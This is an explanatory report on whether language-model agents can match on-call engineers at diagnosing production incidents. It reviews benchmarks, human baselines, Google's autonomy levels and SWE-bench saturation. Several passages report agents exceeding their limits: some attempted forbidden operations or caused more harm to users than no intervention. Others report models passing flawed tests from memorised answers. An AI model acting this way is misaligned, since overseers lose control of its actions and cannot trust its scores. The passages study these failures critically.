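# When will language-model agents match skilled engineers at finding the causes of production incidents?

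## What does finding the root cause of an incident involve?

A production incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a live software service that people or other systems depend on, such as a web shop that stops accepting payments or a mail service that takes half a minute to open a message. "Production" means the live system, as opposed to the copies on which engineers develop and test. Companies that run such services keep an on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to answer alerts and restore the service. The profession that does this work is called site reliability engineering, or SRE. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that one hour of downtime during peak sales costs Amazon up to $100 million in revenue.

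Companies now sell language-model agents, often labeled "AI SRE", to take over part of the engineer's job. A large part of that job is diagnosis, which means working back from the effects of a failure to the condition that caused it.

### From alert to postmortem

Tran and colleagues divide an incident into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. Afterwards, engineers repair whatever broke and write a review of the incident, called a postmortem.

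Detection often starts with a monitoring system. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of thirty incidents, describes a simple case in which availability, the share of requests that succeed, drops below a set level and the monitoring system notifies the on-call engineer. Customers also report problems. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reprints a report from a customer who had stopped a data-streaming job and then began to get three error messages, about a missing stored file, a badly formed connection setting, and a failure to load data into a database. The engineer then has to find out whether the messages are connected and, if so, how.

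Triage settles how severe the incident is and which team should take it. In a major outage, *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, recommends making the system work as well as it can before looking for the cause. Engineers can send traffic away from a broken group of machines, drop some of the traffic, or switch off a subsystem. Google compares this to the training of pilots, whose first duty in an emergency is to fly the airplane. Such an action is a mitigation, whether or not anybody knows the root cause. Engineers should also save logs as they go, since mitigation can change the evidence.

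Engineers or agents can restore a service without finding out why it failed. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents diagnose and repair deliberately broken systems, agents restored the service in 22% to 62% of the runs in which their diagnosis was wrong. Some fixes work on a familiar symptom even when nobody understands the fault. Repair, in the stricter sense, means removing the fault itself, as when a programmer corrects the code or an operator puts back the right configuration. In the postmortem, engineers then record what went wrong, how they found and fixed it, and how to prevent a repeat.

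### Telemetry, dependencies and the chain of failure

An engineer investigating an incident works mostly from telemetry, the data that a running system emits about itself. It comes as metrics (numbers over time, such as requests per second), logs (text records of events) and traces (records of the path one request takes through many services). Traces matter because a modern application is rarely one program. It may consist of dozens or thousands of small services that send each other requests, and each depends on others to work properly.

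The usual vocabulary for how trouble travels through such a system comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They define three terms:

- A failure is an event in which the service delivered deviates from correct service.
- An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

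A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it and it produces an error. The error may then spread inside the component until it affects the service that other components receive. At that point the component has failed, and its failure acts as a fault for the components that depend on it, where the same sequence starts again.

The engineer normally sees the far end of this chain first. A symptom is a visible effect somewhere along the chain, and the root cause is the originating fault that explains the observed failure. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the root cause more practically as the earliest condition in the investigated causal chain that an operator could have acted on. In the survey's example, the alert is a symptom, abandoned orders are the impact, and the configuration of a software release is the cause.

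Symptoms can appear far from their cause. The survey lists several mechanisms that separate them, including services queuing requests, retrying requests that get no answer, and spreading one request over many other services. A slow database, for example, may first show up as a flood of repeated requests at a service two steps away. One fault can also produce several incident reports at once, as Tran and colleagues found when they had to remove duplicates from the public records of large cloud providers.

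### A shop that lost its cart

Clark and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Astronomy Shop, a demonstration web shop made of many small services. Its front end, the part customers use directly, reads the network address of the cart service from a setting named CART_ADDR. The researchers deleted that setting. (Breaking a test system on purpose, so that graders know the true cause, is called fault injection.) Every service kept running, including the cart service, but the front end no longer had an address for cart requests. The product-catalog service played no part in the failure, but its memory limit of 20 MiB (about 21 million bytes) looks low to anyone who comes across it.

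An earlier preprint by Clark and colleagues shows two agents' attempts step by step. Stratus, an agent built for SRE work and running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, began with a scan of the whole system, which showed that every program was running and none had crashed. It then inspected the product catalog, flagged the 20 MiB limit as suspicious, and changed the catalog's configuration. The attempt failed because the cart setting was still missing.

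Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4, started by pulling the traces of cart requests. It found that the requests failed although every program looked healthy. So it read the front end's settings, found that CART_ADDR was missing, and restored it, after which the services recovered.

The memory limit was real and odd, but Stratus had no explanation of how it led to the symptom. If the catalog had run out of memory, it would probably have crashed or restarted, and it had done neither. Even a catalog short of memory would not explain why requests to the cart in particular failed. Oddities like this are common. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise on accidents, the physician Richard Cook argues that complex systems always run with many flaws, most of which do no harm on their own. An investigator who scans a large system for something strange will therefore find it. An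 oddity is a good candidate for the cause only if it accounts for the symptom, and a better one if the symptom disappears when the oddity does.

One pair of runs does not show that Codex is the better diagnostician. Clark and colleagues report that all the agents they evaluated shared a "greedy" habit of treating the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for. On the cart problem, a third agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, blamed the software that collects the traces and, like Stratus, did not inspect the front end in any run.

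In another of their problems, the agents had the right evidence but disregarded it. The researchers had set an invalid password on a database, and a service that needed the database kept crashing because it could not log in. Agents often blamed low memory, even though they had already seen that the network connection to the database worked while the login failed, which fits a password problem but not a memory shortage. In one run, the agent named the password command several times as a possible cause but still concluded that the cause was low memory.

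Clark and colleagues add that a human engineer could pursue several hypotheses together until the real cause emerged. They tested only agents, so this is an expectation, and skilled engineers do chase false leads. Google describes a case from App Engine, its platform for running customers' applications, in which one application had slowed down nearly tenfold. The engineers ruled out extra traffic because the only spike had been brief, and a recent release because the slowdown had begun on a Saturday, days after the last one. Then a developer noticed that the slowdown coincided with a rise in one kind of database call, which often points to a missing index. But when the engineers traced individual requests, they saw that images had slowed down too, even though the images did not come from that database.

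With their theory disproved and a public launch a week away, the engineers advised the customer to move to faster machines, which brought response times down to an acceptable level, and postponed the search for the cause. It turned out to be an old bug in the application's access control that created a permission record on every visit to one particular path. An automated security scan had produced thousands of these records in half an hour, and the application then checked all of them on every request. The engineers had picked a plausible anomaly, much as Stratus did, but unlike Stratus they kept collecting evidence that could prove them wrong.

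### How an agent investigates

Google describes troubleshooting as a loop in which the engineer observes the system, forms hypotheses about what could produce those observations, and tests them by looking for more evidence or by making a controlled change and watching the result. A good test distinguishes between hypotheses. For example, if an application cannot reach its database, the network may be down or the database may be refusing connections, and logging in with the application's own credentials can rule out a refusal. When engineers have no obvious hypothesis, they may check what changed last, or split the system in half and check which half is faulty.

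An agent follows the same loop. It is a language model that repeatedly chooses a tool call, reads the result and decides what to do next. It runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and limits. Clark and colleagues give agents one tool each for metrics, logs, traces, commands that inspect or change the cluster of machines, and submitting an answer. Their agents ran an average of about 19 to 28 read-only cluster commands before they first changed anything. Around 87% of these were one of two basic commands, which list the state of components and print their logs. Claude Code and Codex used only 2% to 3% of their tool calls to query metrics and traces, compared with 15% to 17% for Stratus, which has purpose-built tools for this. Yet the cart problem was solved through traces by an agent that seldom uses them, while Stratus did not look in the right place.

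In real operations, an investigation can continue after a diagnosis. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, an agent that Google uses internally as a first responder to alerts. It runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how human experts handled similar incidents, and draws on material such as monitoring data, logs and playbooks (written instructions for known problems). Once it settles on a cause, it selects a mitigation, which a human must approve for critical operations. It then waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. If it can't identify a cause, or the case falls outside its safe limits, it hands the incident to a human along with everything it has found. This is Google's account of its own system, but the design is still informative because it allows for a wrong first diagnosis.

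### Why diagnosis is not ordinary bug fixing

Language models already write and repair a great deal of code, but diagnosing an incident is a different task. The main difference, according to *Diviner* (2026), which presents a diagnosis agent for large-scale infrastructure, is that coding agents commonly work in a stable workspace with a repeatable build or test signal. A programmer or agent with a failing test can edit the code, rerun the test, and learn within minutes whether the edit helped. An incident comes with an alert instead of such a test, and the alert may show that too many requests are failing without showing where the fault is. Sometimes the alert is also misleading. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that a new feature or an ordinary shift in traffic can look like a failure in the metrics while users notice nothing wrong.

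Unlike a program's code, which sits in a repository, the evidence about an incident is spread across several systems with different clocks, permissions and retention periods, and some of it expires. Many services record only a sample of their traces. *Diviner* warns that a query that times out or covers the wrong hour is not evidence that a symptom is absent. Collecting more evidence can also disturb the system. Google gives the example of detailed logging, which may slow an already slow service further and leave the engineer unsure whether the problem is getting worse by itself. Engineers also cannot always reproduce the failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the design faults that remain in large, complex software are elusive ones that depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

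Several things may also be wrong at once. In one *SREGym* problem, a scheduling mistake keeps a monitoring service from starting, and an unrelated wrong port number breaks the service that handles user identities. Users notice only the second fault, so the agent has to recognise which one to deal with first. Real systems also have short disturbances that go away on their own.

All this happens while customers wait. Google allows agents about two minutes to add context to a new alert, because any delay in mitigation is harmful.

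The contrast has limits, since many bug reports arrive without a failing test and many incidents end with a change to code. In the tests by Clark and colleagues, Claude Code, a general coding agent, correctly diagnosed and repaired more problems than Stratus did with the same underlying model, so coding skill evidently carries over to some extent. But the answer is harder to check for an incident. *Diviner* notes that some incidents never receive a definitive root-cause label, which makes it hard to say afterwards whether the agent was right.

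### Whether there is one root cause

A more basic objection is that an incident may have no single root cause. Cook calls attribution to a root cause "fundamentally wrong". He argues that complex systems have many layers of defence, so a single fault seldom causes an accident. An accident needs several small failures together, each necessary but not sufficient alone. If a failure occurs only when conditions A and B both hold, removing either would have prevented it, so there is no factual basis for calling A "the" cause and B background. John Allspaw applied the argument to web operations in a 2012 post on the blog Kitchen Soap. In the computing literature, Avižienis and colleagues at least partly agree, observing that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to stem from several coexisting faults.

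Google's slow application is one example. The access-control bug had long existed without doing noticeable harm, and the security scan would have been harmless without the bug. A starker example is the metastable failure, in which a system stays broken after the event that triggered it has ended. Clark and colleagues produce one by setting a hotel-booking application to give up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. They load it with 3,000 requests per second and then briefly strain its processors. Requests time out, every service retries at once, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the strain has ended. No agent named both interacting conditions on problems of this type. In one run, Codex found the resource limit but dismissed the application fault as a side effect.

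Cook's objection seems strongest against accident reviews that stop at the first convenient culprit. It applies less to an on-call engineer, who needs to know what to change. The survey defines a root cause as the earliest condition an operator could have acted on, which suits that purpose well enough. But under this definition, the answer depends on how far the investigation went and who counts as an operator. For example, the developers of the slow application could fix the bug, but a security team might have pointed to the scan as the root cause.

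When researchers test an agent by injecting a fault, the root cause is whatever they broke. For a real incident, the agent is usually graded against an answer that people wrote afterwards. Cook argues that knowing the outcome makes the decisive clues look more obvious than they were. An agent credited with finding the root cause of a real incident has matched that written answer, which may leave out a condition that mattered just as much.

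## What would count as matching a skilled on-call engineer?

To show that agents match engineers, we need scores for the engineers too, and researchers have published few. Clark and colleagues tested only agents. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared ten automated methods in a simulated on-call shift, but no engineer worked the same shift. The most direct human scores come from *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), and they cover only chart reading, which is one step of the work.

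### How well people read incident charts

Xie and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University or the monitoring-software company Datadog, built 750 multiple-choice questions from 63 incidents that Datadog resolved in March 2025. Each question comes with charts of one or two metrics and a short description of what they measure. A chart may show anywhere from one line to more than 2,000. The easiest questions ask only whether the chart shows an anomaly. Others ask which lines are abnormal, when the anomaly began or ended, how large it was, or what type it was. The hardest ask whether anomalies in two metrics go together and which came first.

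Four time-series researchers at Datadog answered 188 questions, a random quarter of the set. Two were experts in observability, the monitoring of software through its telemetry, and two were not. Before they could start, each had to get at least 90% of 16 practice questions right.

| Who answered | Questions | All types | Which lines are abnormal | Size of the anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts (two) | 188 | 72.7% | 77.8% | 60.5% |
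| Non-domain experts (two) | 188 | 69.7% | 66.7% | 60.5% |
| Toto-1.0-QA-Experimental (Datadog's own model) | 750 | 63.9% | 47.4% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5 | 750 | 62.7% | 31.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 750 | 61.3% | 31.6% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 750 | 58.1% | 28.9% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 750 | 54.8% | 31.6% | 57.9% |
| The most frequent answer every time | 750 | 45.1% | 36.8% | 17.1% |

The ten-point gap between the domain experts and GPT-5 is misleading because the people answered 188 questions, while the models answered all 750. Xie and colleagues report that GPT-5 got 58 of those 188 wrong, so its accuracy on them was about 69%. That is less than four points below the domain experts and level with the other two testers.

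A gap that small could be chance. The published counts imply that either GPT-5 or the expert, but not both, is right on roughly a third of the questions. At that rate, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is 1.96 × √(⅓ ÷ n), where n is the number of questions. For 188 questions, that is about eight percentage points.

The models and the experts often failed on different questions. Both experts were wrong on 23 questions, and GPT-5 answered 11 of those correctly. At least one expert was right on 46 of the 58 that GPT-5 missed. The experts tended to misread fine details or the instructions. Xie and colleagues attribute this partly to the tedious task and to charts the experts could not interact with. In one case, two metrics spiked five days apart, and neither expert chose the correct answer, which was that the two were unrelated.

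The models more often lacked knowledge of how such systems behave, or made up details. GPT-5 saw no anomaly in a metric that stayed at exactly 1.0, but the experts noticed gaps in the line, which meant a failure had interrupted the data. Gemini 3 Pro read another pair of charts correctly but reversed cause and effect. A queue had filled up and crashed the programs that were emptying it, but Gemini concluded that the queue had filled up because the programs crashed. That may be the worst kind of error in diagnosis, because it leads the engineer to repair a symptom.

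Because the errors differ, Xie and colleagues calculated how often an ideal judge would be right if it saw one expert's answer and one model's, and always picked the correct one when either had it. The result was 87.2%, which they call a "superhuman frontier". But the same judge would do just as well with two experts, at least one of whom was right on 165 of the 188 questions (87.8%). A second opinion is therefore valuable if somebody can tell which opinion is right. The results also suggest that a model can supply that second opinion about as well as another expert, which is useful but falls short of superhuman diagnosis.

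Two experts are too few to represent a profession, and these two were researchers, with no sign that they regularly worked on call. Neither people nor models could request another chart, open a log or test a hypothesis, and no question required them to identify the root cause. The answer key also contains some hindsight, because a model proposed the answers using the engineers' incident discussion and researchers then checked them against the incident reports. The test-takers saw neither source. In April 2026, Datadog's *ARFBench Multimodal Time Series Reasoning Leaderboard* listed the same models as the paper and none above either human group. Companies have since released stronger models, so it is unknown how current ones compare with the four people tested.

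### How often engineers get the cause right

Figures for how often an on-call engineer's first diagnosis is correct are hard to find. The nearest substitute is how often an incident goes to the wrong team, since choosing a team involves a guess about where the fault is. *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019) counted reassignments in 20 Microsoft services. The share of incident reports reassigned at least once ranged from 4% to 92%, and was below 10% in half of the services and above 40% in five. It averaged 41% for incidents at the second-highest severity level and 15% at the lowest, but was only 1.4% at the highest. Reassignment lengthened the time needed to reach the right team about tenfold on average.

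*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a later Microsoft study, gives more favorable figures. When a monitor detected the incident, 90.7% of reports reached the right team the first time. Teams reassigned 14.3% of the reports that came from people.

Reassignment is a rough proxy for how well engineers find causes. An engineer can pick the right team without knowing the cause, and unclear responsibilities can cause reassignments even when everyone understands the fault. Still, the spread in reassignment rates within one company suggests that skilled engineers have no single level of accuracy. An agent that is right 70% of the time might be very helpful for one service and a nuisance for another, so a fair comparison has to test agents and engineers on the same incidents.

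The causes that engineers record afterwards are not fully reliable either. Microsoft engineers tag each postmortem with a root cause. *AutoARTS* (Dogga, Bansal and colleagues) re-examined 1,241 postmortems and found that 29% of the tags were wrong. An agent graded against those tags would score about 71% if it were always right, and 100% if it reproduced every tag, including the wrong ones. Some engineers probably understood the cause but picked the wrong tag, because the tags formed long, flat lists with overlapping entries. In a much larger sample, about 20% of incidents were tagged only "Other".

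Dogga and colleagues also studied 2,051 serious incidents in depth and found an average of 3.6 contributing factors for each. In one, a single customer sent a service 60 times the load it could handle, and the engineer tagged the incident as a load problem. The researchers found several other factors, including:

- Neither the customer's side nor the service limited the rate of requests.
- The code that handled errors failed to release resources.
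- No monitor gave early warning.
- The team could not see its own metrics during the outage, because they were stored alongside the failed service.

An agent that named the unreleased resources would be wrong by the tag and right about something that mattered.

Experts miss factors too. When Dogga and colleagues gave one expert short extracts from the reports of ten incidents, the expert found two contributing factors that they had originally missed. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) follows a convention for incidents with several factors, categorizing each incident by the factor its summary mentions first.

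### How long engineers take

Public timings are scarce, partly because Microsoft's policy allowed both triage studies above to report only relative times. Snowflake's *Troubleshoot Incidents Faster by Giving Your AI SRE Unified Telemetry* (2026) uses figures from customers of the company's monitoring product. It reports that a complex incident takes 10 minutes to detect, 120 to investigate and 15 to repair. A full root-cause analysis takes another 370 minutes, and Snowflake puts the completion rate at 30%. Snowflake sells an AI SRE and benefits from a slow human baseline, so the times may be overstated.

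The Azure incidents in Dogga and colleagues' study took far longer. The mean time to mitigate was 13 hours when load was a factor, 16 hours when a dependency was, and 58 hours when someone had made a mistake in code, configuration or instructions. These were serious incidents, a few very long ones can raise a mean, and the times include repair as well as diagnosis. Still, a vendor that promises to make investigation "ten times faster" could be starting from two hours or two days, depending on which figure for human engineers it uses.

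### Accuracy, speed and the cost of a wrong answer

An agent could match engineers in one respect and fall well short in another. At least five respects are worth judging separately: accuracy, speed, the rate of confident wrong answers, the range of systems it can handle, and fitness to act unsupervised.

An agent's measured accuracy depends heavily on how its diagnoses are graded. Clark and colleagues found that tests requiring an exact match with a fixed label often mark correct diagnoses as wrong. They had a language model grade each diagnosis against a checklist, and compared its grades with a human expert's on 100 diagnoses. Agreement was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two other models doing the same grading reached only 0.70 and 0.76.

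*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) points out that grading only the final answer gives two agents the same credit for the same correct answer, even if one of them never collected the evidence for it. An engineer who has to act on an unsupported answer must still do much of the investigation.

An agent's speed is hard to judge separately from its wrong answers, because even a fast wrong answer can delay the investigation. Suppose an engineer needs 120 minutes to investigate alone and 10 minutes to confirm a correct answer from an agent, but loses an extra hour to a wrong one. If Agent A is right in 75% of incidents and confidently wrong in 25%, the average investigation takes 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 180 = 52.5 minutes. Agent B is right in only 65% but saves more time, because it returns "cause unknown" in the rest and the average investigation takes 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 120 = 48.5 minutes.

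The 120 minutes is Snowflake's figure, and the other numbers are invented. The tenfold delay after choosing the wrong team suggests that a false lead can waste much more time than these numbers imply. ARFBench cannot measure this because it gave no option to decline to answer.

Breadth matters because much of the work is unfamiliar. *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (2022) tested a tool that looked up likely causes in past investigations. Its suggestions included a close match to the true cause in 28 of 50 real incidents. The engineers judged that the other 22 had causes nobody had seen before. The tool is far older and simpler than today's agents, but any system that handled only familiar incidents would have left those 22, or 44%, to people. An average score can also hide narrow weaknesses. On ARFBench, GPT-5 judged the size of an anomaly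 at least as well as the experts, but when asked which lines were abnormal, it did worse than it would have by always choosing the most frequent answer.

### Google's levels of autonomy

Fitness to act unsupervised is the hardest of the five to judge from a test score. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how Google grades it, on a scale from L0 to L4:

| Level | Investigates | Approves the action | Carries it out | Directs a response of many steps |
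|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| L1, assisted | AI | Human | Human | Human |
| L2, partial autonomy | AI | Human | AI | Human |
| L3, high autonomy | AI | AI | AI | Human |
| L4, full autonomy | AI | AI | AI | AI |

At L3, the agent acts alone only in well-defined situations, and humans still handle new ones. At L4, it has to plan a series of steps for incidents that no simple playbook covers, watch the effect of each step, undo any that make things worse, and continue until the system is stable. AI Operator, Google's first-responder agent, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents.

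The requirements rise with the level. L1 requires little more than tools that people use. Google regards the step from L2 to L3 as critical, because an L3 agent changes live systems without anyone's approval. To make that step, an agent has to show sustained success on a statistically significant number of cases, judged against answers that human experts have verified. "Undo the release" counts as correct only if the agent also gives the exact program and version.

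Google places root-cause identification on a separate scale for its investigation dashboards, as the highest of four capabilities. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "distinct from" L4, which also requires autonomous action and complex planning. One of their examples shows why. Sending traffic away from a group of machines may be low-risk on an ordinary day but high-risk at a regional peak. An agent could correctly diagnose the fault in those machines and still cause a larger outage by redirecting traffic at the wrong time.

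For this reason, agents at Google change production only through a separate control system. It runs safety checks on each request first and can downgrade an L3 request to L2, so that a human has to approve it. Engineers can also halt all the agents at once.

Conversely, *SREGym* showed that an agent can often restore a service after a wrong diagnosis, so good results at L3 do not prove that it finds causes well.

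### Four milestones

The question of when agents will match engineers therefore has several answers. The four milestones below are working definitions, not an industry standard, and others could reasonably choose different thresholds.

- **Test parity:** agents equal skilled engineers on the same test, with the same tools and time.
- **Blind-comparison parity:** on fresh real incidents, graders who do not know the author find agents' diagnoses at least as good as engineers'.
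- **First-responder parity:** agents handle a defined class of alerts without human checking, with results no worse than engineers'.
- **Full on-call parity:** agents hold the primary on-call role for all incidents, including new kinds, with results no worse than engineers'.

| Milestone | Sample and period | Comparison group | Grading | Met when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test parity | 500 unpublished problems with injected faults, in several applications; one round of testing | At least 20 engineers with on-call experience | Checklist based on the known fault; experts recheck a sample | Agents are at most five points less accurate, with 95% confidence |
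| Blind-comparison parity | 500 consecutive incidents from at least five companies, over six months | Engineers who diagnose the same incidents without seeing the agent's answer | Three experienced graders for each pair of diagnoses | Agents win at least as many pairs as they lose, with no more confident wrong answers |
| First-responder parity | 2,000 alerts of a class fixed in advance, over at least six months | Engineers, who receive a random half of the alerts | Time from alert to mitigation, repeat failures within a week, harmful actions | Agents do no worse on any of the three |
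| Full on-call parity | Every incident in at least 20 varied services, for a year | Engineers on call for the same services in randomly chosen weeks | Harm to users, time to mitigate, harmful actions; new kinds of incident counted separately | Agents do no worse on any measure, with no more help than an engineer gets |

The figure of 500 comes from the formula used for ARFBench above. If the agent and the engineer again differ on about a third of cases, 500 cases reduce the margin of error to five points. At Snowflake's two hours per investigation, 500 attempts would take 1,000 hours of skilled engineers' time, which helps to explain why so few tests have a human baseline.

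#### Test parity

An agent could pass such a test only because the engineers were at a disadvantage. On-call engineers know their own systems, including which alarms are usually false and what tends to break. They lose much of that advantage if researchers test them on an unfamiliar demonstration online shop, while the agent's developers may have spent months adapting its harness to the same shop. The engineers should have time to learn the application before the test. The problems must also be unpublished, so that the agent cannot have seen the answers in training.

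Time limits can also distort the result. Tian and colleagues deliberately set a harsher pace than normal operations, injecting about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at once, and withdrawing each after four to twelve minutes. The best method scored only 41.3 out of 100, but engineers who need two hours for a complex investigation might also repair very few faults in the time allowed. Equal scores might therefore show only that the test was too hard for both.

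#### Blind-comparison parity

Using real incidents avoids artificial faults, but their records can contain hindsight. Engineers update an incident's description as they learn more, so an agent that reads the final version may find the answer in it. To prevent this, *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023) gave its models only the title and summary from when the incident was opened. An agent that investigates needs more than that, so a fair trial would block its access to the engineers' discussion and collect the agent's and the engineers' diagnoses at the same time.

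An agent could also score well by copying its answers from earlier incidents. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023), a study of a Microsoft email service, found that incidents with the same or similar causes often recur within a short period. Engineers sensibly reuse earlier answers too, but results for repeats and for new causes should be reported separately. Testing on consecutive incidents also prevents anyone from leaving out those that never received a clear explanation.

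This kind of blind grading is feasible. In *Insights Generator* (2026), professional software engineers judged diagnostic reports on failed agent runs without knowing which system had produced them, though all the reports came from AI systems. Graders comparing a model's diagnosis with an engineer's may recognize the model's prose or prefer it because it is fluent, so an editor would have to put both diagnoses into the same short format. The graders should also see evidence that emerged later, or they may reward the more plausible diagnosis over the correct one.

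#### First-responder parity

An agent could reach this milestone just because the alerts chosen were easy. Some alerts clear without any action, and others need only the same restart every time. An agent may do as well as an engineer on these, but so may a simple script. In Tian and colleagues' test, a fixed set of rules with no language model came second among the ten methods. A trial should therefore test a script alongside the agent and the engineers. If the script also matches the engineers, that class of alerts is too easy to test diagnosis.

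An agent could also look good by handing every difficult alert to a person, so its results have to include the time until that person restores the service. Google has enough incidents that it can already run randomized comparisons of its incident tools, and the same method would work here.

The labels can also be wrong. To collect verified answers, Google shows engineers a machine-generated suggestion of what they did to mitigate an incident, and they accept, change or reject it. This saves effort, but a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is only nearly right, which would bias the labels toward the machine's output.

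Rare harm is difficult to rule out. If an agent handles 1,000 alerts without a harmful action, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000) at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for a class of alerts with minor consequences.

This milestone doesn't have to come after the first two. Google already lets AI Operator act alone on minor incidents, although showing parity would also require comparing it with engineers on the same alerts.

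#### Full on-call parity

Tian and colleagues' simulated shift is a useful model for the last milestone. The agent receives a stream of noisy alerts instead of a description of an incident, and it has to work out which alerts belong together while dealing with several faults at once. The researchers record how many of its actions reach beyond the services an incident affects, and halve its score if it attempts a forbidden operation. They also compare the harm to users with a run in which nobody intervenes, and some agents caused more harm than that.

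To check that an agent gets no more help than an engineer does, we have to count that help carefully, because on-call engineers seldom work alone. In the Microsoft records that Dogga and colleagues sampled, about nine engineers discussed the average incident. An agent may consult people too, but if colleagues quietly take over the hard cases, the agent will be listed as on call while people do the diagnosis.

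A company could also make the agent's job easier, for example by releasing fewer changes in the weeks when it is on call. Assigning weeks at random helps only if developers don't know which weeks are the agent's, and that would be hard to arrange. Twenty services may also have only a handful of severe outages between them in a year, too few to show whether an agent handles them as well as a skilled engineer.

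## How fast have agents improved at fixing software bugs?

Bug fixing has one of the longest records of test scores among the skills an on-call agent needs. In 2023, the best model fixed about 2% of the bugs in the best-known test. By mid-2026, the best agent fixed about 95% in a cleaned-up version of that test. Agents have clearly become much better at programming, though the highest scores overstate the improvement.

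### SWE-bench, from 2% to 95%

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a test of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each problem comes from a real issue, which is a public bug report or change request. The model receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each fix is graded with two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and passes after a correct fix. The other passes on the original code and must still pass after the edit, to confirm that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests and gets credit only if all of them pass. The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45.

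Some SWE-bench problems were unfair because the issue was ambiguous or the tests accepted only one of several good fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then reported their scores on it with nearly every new model.

| Date | Problems | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Full set (2,294) | 1.96% |
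| About August 2025 | Verified (500) | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Verified (500) | 80.9% |
| June 2026 | Verified (500) | 95.0% |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others because the Verified set leaves out many of the unfair problems. The last row is less certain than the rest. It comes from Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that cites two public leaderboards for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. CodingFleet, another vendor, reports 93.9% for the same model.

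Harnesses also differ. In February 2026, SWE-bench's maintainers tested the current models themselves, using the same small harness for all of them. Willison (2026) welcomed the run in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because the scores did not come from the labs. According to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 75.6%. A test that ranks a model slightly below its predecessor has trouble separating the best systems, which is the usual sign of saturation.

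### Why OpenAI gave up on the Verified set

That same month, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other companies to do the same. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests import a function named get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

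OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain problems or their fixes, sometimes word for word. On another problem, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the issue did not mention, but GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced it.

These findings make the later 95% hard to interpret. If all 82 flawed problems had been impossible, no agent could have scored above 83.6%. A score of 95% leaves only 25 failures, so Claude Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the flawed problems. It may have remembered some fixes and guessed others from each project's conventions. Those passes are weak evidence of how it would handle a new bug in a company's private code.

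Memorization can't explain most of the rise since 2023, because agents have also improved on newer tests. But OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in its preferred replacement, SWE-bench Pro, were also broken. CodingFleet lists Claude Fable 5 at 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If both figures are right, at least a tenth of the tasks are broken but the model still passed them.

### Harder tests of programming

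Engineers also hold each other's work to a higher standard than passing the tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of research by the evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing code quality and broken conventions.

FrontierCode, a test from the coding company Cognition, tries to measure that difference by judging whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's change into the project. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The test grades each change using hidden tests and a list of criteria written by the maintainer. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says the criteria cover whether the change behaves correctly, damages existing features, is clean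 and follows the project's conventions. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison.

Terminal-Bench is closer to an on-call engineer's working conditions, because the agent uses a computer's command line. Its recent history shows how quickly a test can become too easy and how much a score depends on the choice of tasks. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks, and Snorkel AI, which hosts a leaderboard, reports that version 2.1 repaired 28 of them. Some had time or memory limits too tight for valid solutions, and others had instructions that did not match their tests. After the repairs, no task remained unsolved. By October 2026 the best score was 87.64%, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Vals AI has since archived the test.

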